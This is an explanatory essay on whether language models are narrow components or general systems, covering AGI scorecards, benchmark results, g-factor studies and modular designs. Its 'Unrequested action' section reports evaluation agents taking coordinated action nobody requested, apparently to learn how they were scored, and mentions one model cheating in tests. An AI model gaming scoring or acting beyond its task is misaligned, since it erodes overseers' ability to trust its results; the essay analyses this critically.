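To measure exactly how much the model and the harness each contributed, researchers would need to run Claude Opus 4.6 with equally good context management. If it still scored close to zero, the harness would be useful only to a model that could already explore. If it scored 40%, the early failures would have had much more to do with lost information than with a lack of agency. The two contributions need not add up neatly, because a model that takes better notes would gain more from the same harness.

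What the harness contributes also matters. Every model needs some harness to pass it the state of the game and carry out its moves. A harness that included the rules of the games, or a search program written for them, would have done the hard part itself. Context management, which is closer to the notes of the online shop's assistant than to a frontal lobe, only controls which earlier observations the model can still see, so the model still has to decide what to try next.

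The right figure therefore depends on the claim. For comparing trained networks, 62.7% is better because it keeps the support constant. For whether a system built around a language model can learn an unfamiliar game, 99.9% is the relevant result, and it shows that one can. Either score makes it hard to defend the claim that such systems can act only on explicit instructions.

ARC-AGI-3 is still much easier than most open-ended work in one respect, because its games respond to every move at once, a wrong move does little harm, and the goal is unambiguous once the player has discovered it. Agents had no such feedback when METR asked them to design a useful test. Developers have also known the format since its launch and may have trained their models on similar games. The ARC Prize Foundation says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI.

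### Unrequested action

In August 2026, METR reported that in July, agents in an OpenAI evaluation had taken coordinated action that nobody had requested, apparently to understand how the evaluation scored them. Some people will see this as agency, and others as a task that went wrong.

These descriptions are compatible if "agency" is used in List's weaker sense. A system can pursue a goal wrongly only if it pursues a goal at all, and the simplest explanation of coordinated steps towards the same end is that the agents had an aim. The agents were still not autonomous by Barandiaran and Almendros's standard, because their developers had made the score important.

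It is harder to tell whether the agents had acquired purposes beyond their task. An interest in the scoring is poor evidence that they had, because reinforcement learning rewards high scores however a model gets them. This probably also explains GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in METR's tests. Better evidence would be an aim that persisted across unrelated tasks, including tasks where pursuing it brought no reward and where the instructions forbade it.

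There may be no sharp boundary between misunderstanding a task and having a habit. *Transforming Agency* traces human purposes to networks of habits that sustain themselves. If training repeatedly strengthens a model's tendency to look for whatever scores its work, and that tendency appears in many kinds of tasks, it begins to resemble a habit more than a misunderstanding of one task. It would still differ from a human habit because the model doesn't depend on it to survive.

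An agent that lacks autonomy can still be harmful. Barandiaran and Almendros themselves warn against dismissing language models as mere statistical machines, because people who do so tend to blame the risks on exaggerated beliefs about the models and overlook what the models can do.

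## How general today's systems are, and whether the missing parts can be added

The fourth claim in the speech-centre comparison is that a language model is narrow AI. Current systems are broader than a chess program, but they may still fall far short of an educated adult. Measuring any gap requires a list of what an educated adult can do.

### The AGI scorecard

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard for AGI and divides that adult's abilities into ten, each worth 10% of the score. The list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from over a century of statistical studies of ability tests. Graders give an AI system tasks like those in human intelligence tests and add up the marks, and a score of 100% counts as AGI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of language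 models, is a co-author.

| Ability (10 points each) | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in algebra or calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
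| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Summarise the end of a story read yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the same shape after a rotation | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy a passage against the clock | 3 | 3 |
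| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The ten abilities only partly match the parts that critics say are missing. Planning is worth one point out of 100, so a system that couldn't plan at all could still score 99%. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out physical skills such as movement and touch, and nothing on their list covers having goals of one's own.

Lasting memory is worth ten points, and neither model got any of them. Some of the example tasks are easy for a chatbot that keeps notes, such as recalling an address the user mentioned earlier that day. But Hendrycks and colleagues regard long context windows and searchable stores as "capability contortions", in which a system uses one strength to hide a weakness. They argue that these workarounds are inefficient and break down over days or weeks. The objection is fair for skills, which notes preserve poorly. It seems too strict for simple facts,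 and a grader who tested the whole product instead of the network might well award a few points.

Hendrycks and colleagues' scorecard website lists results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Later models are much better at planning and at many visual puzzles, so they would probably score higher, but nobody can work out their totals from other tests, which use different tasks and standards. A model with full marks for everything except memory storage would score 90%.

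### How much one missing ability should count

Hendrycks and colleagues say that equal weights are only one reasonable choice. They also warn that a total can mislead, since a system could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia because it had no lasting memory. They therefore recommend publishing the ten separate scores. Changing the weights doesn't make much difference to GPT-5's total. If memory storage counted for 20% and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 80% equally, the total would fall from 57% to 51%.

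The method of combining the scores matters more. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an ordinary average lets a strength make up for a missing faculty. He uses a family of averages instead:

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) ÷ 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores, each between 0 and 1. When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. Lower values of p penalise weak abilities more heavily, and as p approaches zero the result approaches the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes the tenth root. Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-5 gets 24% and GPT-4 gets 7%. (He worked from slightly different scores that gave GPT-5 an ordinary average of 58%.)

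A single zero would make many of these averages zero, so Fourati replaces it with 0.000001. He says this number is too small to affect the scores, but it has a large effect on the result. With the scores in the table, GPT-5's geometric mean is about 15%. If the replacement were 0.01, which is still a negligible ability, the geometric mean would be 39% and Fourati's overall measure would be about 36%. His measure is also very sensitive to improvement in the weakest ability. Raising memory storage from 0% to 30% would lift GPT-5's ordinary average by only three points, to 60%, but its geometric mean would rise from 15% to 54%.

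Fourati's 24% is therefore no more objective than 57%. He argues that 24% is closer to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult reasoning test on which versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. But this rough match is weak support, because the two scales have different units and GPT-5 would have scored higher on an easier test.

Some people doubt that any such list can capture what is missing. The forum post *a bad definition of agi* imagines a hairdresser who gives a customer exactly the haircut she asked for and then tells her it looks awful. It argues that language models are shallow in a similar way, even compared with a twelve-year-old, although it is hard to say what they lack. This complaint is so vague that it is hard to test, but it points to a possible gap in the scorecard. Psychologists derived the ten abilities from differences between people. An ability that nearly every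 healthy adult has to the same degree produces few such differences, so the statistics can miss it.

### Whether scores on different tests rise together

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. He proposed that people differ in a general ability, which he called *g*. In human studies, a single common factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in scores.

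Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applied the same method to language models, treating each model as a person taking the tests. He had complete scores for 19 models on five tests of general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. He rescaled the tests so that each had a variance of 1, for a total of 5, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests that captured the most variation. This combination had a variance of 4.5, or 90% of the total.

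Later models tend to be better at everything, which by itself would make the scores rise together. When Krakauer removed this trend, the common factor still accounted for 77% of the variance. His sample is small, but studies with larger samples have found similar results. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac examined 591 models and found a general factor that accounted for 65.6% of the variance, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). These results count against the idea that a language model's abilities are unrelated to each other. A model that is better at science questions is usually also better at programming.

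Correlated test scores don't show that one mechanism inside the models produces all their abilities. Models learn from much of the same text, and developers who can afford a larger network usually improve several abilities together. Han and colleagues found largely separate neurons for language and for different kinds of reasoning, but a better training run could strengthen them all at once. Krakauer makes the same distinction for people, whose test scores may rise together without a single mental ability causing it. Ilić and Gignac thought the common factor in the models' scores was better described as achievement, which is closer to learned knowledge than to the ability to solve new problems.

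A common factor also provides no information about abilities that every model lacks. If every model scores zero on a test of lasting memory, the scores don't vary, so they can't lower the correlations between the other tests. For the same reason, a group of people who had all lost their memories might still show a normal *g*.

Krakauer thinks the common factor is weakening as models specialise. On four of the tests, it explained 92% of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024, when OpenAI introduced o1. He says the change can't be confirmed statistically. After he removed the common factor, seven of the ten correlations between tests became negative, and the average was −0.24. This is much weaker evidence of specialisation than it appears. When five tests contribute almost equally to a common factor, removing it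 leaves each model with five remainders that add up to about zero. If the remainders vary by similar amounts, their average correlation has to be about −0.25.

### Simple tests that strong models fail

In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) also found a general factor in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. They then gave ten models, mostly from 2025, three tests that psychologists use on people. One was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the player sorts cards by colour, shape or number without being told the rule, and the rule changes without warning. Neurologists have long used it with patients who have frontal-lobe damage, because many such patients keep following the old rule.

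The models did best on card sorting, where more of them reached the human range than on the other two tests. That result doesn't fit the image of a lobotomised mind very well. But GPT-5 scored zero on the same kind of task in the scorecard, so the result may depend heavily on how researchers present the task.

The models had more trouble with a search game. Tokens are hidden in a set of boxes, and the player has to find them all without reopening boxes that can't contain one. Eleven people averaged 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 when they could see their earlier moves. The models always had a record of earlier moves, but several still scored close to zero on the harder version when it was presented as images. GPT-5 scored 0.631 with images alone and 0.989 when the researchers added text that contained no new information. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that the models have trouble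 using information they already have, whereas people's main difficulty is remembering the state of the game.

Performance also varied between identical runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 over three runs of the easier image version, with a standard deviation of 0.38, so it must have done well in at least one run and badly in another. A person who had just played the game well would rarely fail it completely on the next try.

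### A fast gain in mathematics

Abilities can also change very unevenly over time. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the original 50 problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 42 of the 43 problems in a corrected set (97.6%). It then solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

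The two percentages come from different versions of the test. Epoch corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so some early answers may have received unfair marks. But the corrections can't plausibly explain most of the rise from two or three solved problems to nearly all of them. Anyone who concluded in July 2025 that language models would never do this kind of mathematics was proved wrong within 14 months.

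This entire advance would add nothing to the score on the AGI scorecard, because GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics. The scorecard measures whether a system can do what an educated adult can do, and hardly any educated adults can solve Tier 4 problems. A system can therefore become far better than people in one field without becoming more general. Mathematics is also unusually easy to train for, since software can check many kinds of answer. The speed of this gain is a poor guide to progress on lasting memory or judgement, but it is a reason to be cautious about calling those abilities unreachable.

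### The claim that human-level intelligence is already here

In the Nature commentary *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answer yes. The four work in philosophy, computer science and linguistics. Erika Johnson, in a summary for the University of California, describes the three levels of evidence they consider. The first is ordinary conversation and basic literacy. The second is expert performance, including gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people achieve. Chen and colleagues say that leading language models have reached the first two levels and that general intelligence doesn't require the third.

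Part of their evidence for this is a Turing test in which people judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual humans, according to an extract reproduced in Briefly's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* describes their answers to the objections that models lack world models, know only words and have no agency. Their general reply is that many features of human intelligence are not essential to intelligence itself.

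This is a good reply to anyone who demands a body or a will before calling something intelligent. It is less convincing about memory, because Henry Molaison remained intelligent after his operation but no longer matched the abilities of an ordinary adult. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) identifies a related problem, that Chen and colleagues move from "general intelligence" to "Artificial General Intelligence" as if they meant the same thing. In an everyday sense, a system has general intelligence if it can handle many kinds of problem, whereas the scorecard's definition of AGI is far more demanding.

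Another objection is that scores can't be compared so directly, because they don't mean the same thing for a person and a machine. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute argued this in *How do we know how smart AI systems are?* (2023). An exam is a useful test of a person because someone who can answer its questions can usually handle related ones, but a model may have seen the questions in training, found a shortcut, or learned an ability that fails after a small change of wording. On this account, we should expect uneven results from a model, because it can have one ability without the others that usually accompany it in people. In the study by Beger and colleagues, from Mitchell's own group, for example, o3 sometimes reached correct answers through unintended rules.

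Mitchell warns against inferring from one set of successes that a model has all the abilities a person with those successes would have. A high score can still reflect real ability. If a model solves a new research problem, that result counts even if the model fails at other tasks.

Marcus has criticised such claims more sharply. In September 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived" about GPT-6 Astra. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". That criticism fits Huang's post, but Chen and colleagues gave both evidence and definitions. Forrester objects that Marcus helped to define AGI in terms of an educated adult, yet now points to ten requirements from a bet, several of which look more like superintelligence. One requirement is to make Nobel-calibre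 discoveries, which nearly everyone alive would fail to meet.

LeCun rejects the word "general" because he thinks human intelligence is specialised too. He argues that chess champions seem brilliant only in comparison with other people, since a cheap computer plays better. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that no system can be best at everything, but said the human brain can learn an enormous range of things. His distinction brings the argument back to learning, where the scorecard shows the largest gap.

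Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* uses a practical definition, under which a system is AGI only if employers would prefer to hire it over a person for almost any job. That is clearly not yet true. Chen and colleagues can accept this and still call the systems generally intelligent, because most of the dispute is about which standard should define AGI. Current language models are not narrow in the way a chess program is by any of these standards, but they fall well short of AGI on both the scorecard and the employer's test.

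### LeCun's six modules

If language models are incomplete, developers could either extend them or make them one part of a different design. The best-known alternative is the six-module design LeCun set out in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). Meta's V-JEPA 2, the video system that controlled robot arms, shows how far his group had got with each module by 2025.

| Module | What it does | Counterpart in the V-JEPA 2 robot tests |
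|---|---|---|
| Perception | Estimates the state of the world from sensor data | The video encoder |
| World model | Fills in what the senses miss and predicts the effects of actions | The predictor trained on video of robot arms |
| Cost | Rates how bad a state is for the system | The difference between the predicted scene and a photograph of the goal |
| Actor | Proposes actions and looks for the best sequence | Software that tried out many possible movements |
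| Short-term memory | Stores past and predicted states with their costs | No separate module |
| Configurator | Adjusts the other modules to the task and sets subgoals | The researchers, who supplied photographs of intermediate steps |

The cost module has two parts. One is fixed by the designers and represents basic drives, such as avoiding damage or being curious. The other, the critic, learns to predict what the fixed cost will be later. To plan, the actor looks for the actions that make the total predicted cost as small as possible:

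total cost = C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … + C(sₙ), where each new state is s′ = f(s, a)

Suppose a robot has to carry a full cup to a table. Its world model predicts that walking quickly will spill the drink, at a total cost of 9, and that walking slowly will take longer but spill nothing, at a cost of 4. The robot therefore takes the first slow step, looks again and replans. LeCun also describes a faster mode, in which the system acts directly on what it perceives. It can learn these quick responses from plans it has already worked out, as a driver learns to change gear without thinking.

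None of the six modules handles language, which LeCun thinks can come later. The design reverses the usual approach of starting with a language model and adding vision and tools.

LeCun's group began with I-JEPA (2023), which learned to predict representations of hidden parts of images, and followed it with versions for video. DINO-WM (2024), from a team at New York University that included LeCun, planned how to do simulated tasks such as getting through a maze. *LeJEPA* (2025), by Randall Balestriero and LeCun, introduced a new way to stop the encoder from giving everything the same representation. It makes the representations spread out in a particular mathematical pattern, whereas V-JEPA 2 relies on a slowly changing copy of the encoder. LeCun and university colleagues used LeJEPA's method in LeWorldModel (2026), a small world model that learns directly from pixels. LeCun's company, AMI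 Labs, is pursuing the same general approach.

These systems show that several of the modules can work. The configurator is much less developed, and LeCun's 2022 paper left open how it would learn to divide a complicated task into subgoals. Language models do this fairly well. For example, even a modest chatbot will suggest finding a sponge first when asked how to clear up a spilled drink.

### Language models as one part among several

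Google's SayCan, a robot system from 2022, used a language model for this purpose. The robot already had a set of skills, each with a short description. The language model estimated how useful each skill would be as the next step, and a separate network estimated whether the skill would succeed in the robot's current position. The robot chose the highest product:

score = usefulness × chance of success

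With invented figures, "use the vacuum cleaner" might score 0.6 for usefulness but only 0.1 for success, because there is no vacuum cleaner nearby. Multiplying the two gives 0.06. "Find a sponge" might score 0.5 and 0.8, which gives 0.40, so the robot looks for a sponge. The language model's score reflects what people usually do about spills, while the other network's score reflects what this robot can do now. This is close to the design the speech-centre comparison implies, though even here the language model supplies common sense as well as words.

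Goertzel argues for a larger role for the other parts. In his 2023 paper on generative AI and AGI, he traced many weaknesses of language models, including invented facts and poor multi-step reasoning, to gaps in their basic design. He concluded that improving them step by step was not a practical route to human-level AGI with any realistic amount of computing power. His own project, OpenCog Hyperon, stores facts and procedures in a shared network. Logical inference, neural networks and other methods can read and change that network, and a language model could be one of these methods.

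Goertzel's argument was about models from mid-2023, and one of its main examples, their failure at multi-step reasoning, has since weakened. Later models can write valid plans hundreds of steps long, with a language model still at the centre. Developers changed a good deal to get there, including how they train models and how long the models reason. Whether this counts as the incremental improvement that Goertzel doubted depends on how broadly one reads him. The gap in lasting memory fits his diagnosis better, since it comes directly from weights that stay fixed after training.

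Cameron Buckner, who co-wrote *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, proposes using language models as the inner speech of a larger system. People often talk to themselves to keep a goal in mind or get through a difficult task, as when a driver mutters "second left, then the bridge". In this design, other parts of the system would handle perception, memory and imagination, and the language model would produce sentences for them to use. The sentences would help coordinate those parts without having to contain all the information they hold.

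Reasoning models already use text in a similar way when they generate intermediate text before answering, but the same network both produces and processes that text. In Buckner's proposal, a sentence could direct a visual system to look at something, and the result could change the next sentence. A chatbot that examines parts of a photograph while it reasons comes closer to this, so the difference between a reasoning model and a system with inner speech may be one of degree.

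An essay in The Gradient argues that combining separate parts is itself a mistake. According to the essay, connecting systems for text, images and other kinds of data will produce something that only looks general, not AGI that can reason through movement or coordinate with others. It proposes starting with a body that acts in the world. Models' failures on simple visual puzzles support its doubts about combined systems. But current systems that learn mainly from video or robot movement are less general than language models, so the evidence doesn't yet favour the essay's alternative either.

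### Language models as the centre

The opposing view is that the language model is becoming the centre of a complete system, more like the part of the brain that coordinates the rest than like the speech centre. In a 2023 talk, Karpathy compared it to the kernel of an operating system, the core program that manages a computer's memory and devices. A language model can likewise select which documents to read, which tools to use and what to save for later.

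In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) use the scorecard, which Khoja co-authored, to estimate what is left to do. They sort the remaining work into three levels of difficulty, which are ordinary research and engineering, breakthroughs on the scale of the first reasoning models, and changes as large as the invention of the transformer, the standard design for language models. They think ordinary work will probably close every gap except lasting memory, which they think needs a breakthrough.

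For vision, Khoja and Hiscott cite part of a spatial reasoning test called SPACE, on which GPT-4o scored 43.8% in 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in 2025. The human average is 88.9%, so about 60% of the gap closed in 15 months. On a test of remembering a route through space, GPT-4o scored 38.8% and GPT-5 scored 59.7%. They expected ordinary progress to help with IntPhys 2 as well, although models still did little better than chance on that test and their scores showed no upward trend.

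Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on a repost of the essay, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident. A system can't score above 95% without at least half the marks for lasting memory, so his forecast depends largely on progress on that problem, which he considers the hardest.

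Recent progress partly supports his view. In a January 2025 interview quoted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, Hassabis named reasoning, hierarchical planning and long-term memory as missing. Reasoning has since improved greatly, and agents complete far longer tasks, which usually involve dividing the work into smaller parts. Long-term memory has improved mainly through note-taking. Developers made most of this progress by extending language models, so at least some of the "missing parts" did not need a separate module.

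Todd warns against assuming that better software around the model will supply all the missing parts, because he thinks some gaps are in the model's own skills. He adds that building this software is itself part of the problem. The ARC-AGI-3 results are consistent with both points, since GPT-6 Astra gained a great deal from a better harness but still had to work out the games.

### A workspace inside the model

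A central system would need a way to share information among its specialised processes. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988 that the human brain does this through a "global workspace". Many specialised processes work in parallel, but only a little information at a time enters the workspace, where all of them can use it. If someone notices smoke, for example, that information can affect what they say, where they look, what they remember and whether they leave the building. Stanislas Dehaene and others later developed the idea into a theory of how the brain makes information conscious.

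In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues reported a set of representations inside a language model that resembles a workspace, meaning a small set of concepts held in a form that many of the model's processes can use. A speech centre would not coordinate the rest of a mind, so if a language model has such a workspace, it has something more like a general-purpose centre, at least for the information it receives.

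The resemblance is strong evidence of a workspace only if it is causal. Almost anything that one layer of a language model computes is available to later layers, so availability alone would not distinguish a workspace. If there is one, changing a representation in it should affect several unrelated uses of that representation, such as describing an object, reasoning about it and deciding what to do with it. The model should also be able to handle ordinary grammar without the workspace. Even clear evidence of a workspace would leave the system's other gaps in place, because a workspace can share only the information that reaches it. It doesn't provide vision or keep anything after the context window empties. It also wouldn't establish that the model is conscious, since that depends on whether Baars and Dehaene are right about consciousness.

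### What surveyed researchers believe

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey with 475 respondents, in which 76% said "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. Critics of language models often cite this figure, and Chen and colleagues also mention it.

The wording leaves room for several opinions. Someone who expected AGI to come from language models with better memory could have answered "unlikely", because adding memory isn't scaling up. Someone else might have counted reinforcement learning and tools as current approaches. The question was also about whether scaling would be enough, so the answers don't show how many respondents thought language models would have no part in AGI. Most of the progress in planning and mathematics described here came after the survey.

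A larger survey shows how much wording can matter. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Grace and colleagues asked one group when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and the combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. They asked another group when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and the 50% date was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but they are 69 years apart. Researchers' forecasts are evidence of what specialists find plausible, but they depend too much on phrasing to settle whether language models need a new design.

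### What would count against each side

If a system built around a language model became clearly better at an unfamiliar job over six months, without its developer retraining it or writing new software for it, that would be evidence against the view that language models can only ever be a component. The improvement would have to include skills as well as stored facts. Reliable performance on new physical tasks, by a system that learned about the world mostly from text, would be equally strong evidence against LeCun's view. He could not explain either result by saying that the model had seen the answers before.

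The case that language models can become complete systems would be weaker if several more years of heavy investment still improved them only at tasks that software can check. It would be weaker still if another design learned to act in unfamiliar places from far less data, and adding a language model gave it little beyond the ability to talk. No other design has yet done this across nearly as wide a range of tasks as language models can handle.

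A mixed result is more likely than either extreme, and both sides could then claim to have been right. If a company added a memory network to a language model and the combination learned on the job, LeCun's supporters could say that the language model needed a new module, while Khoja could say that it needed one breakthrough. Researchers could test these descriptions by ablation, switching off the language model to see what the rest of the system can do. The language model would be a component if the system could still recognise objects, make plans and pursue a task, and the centre if all that remained was a camera, a store of memories and some motors.
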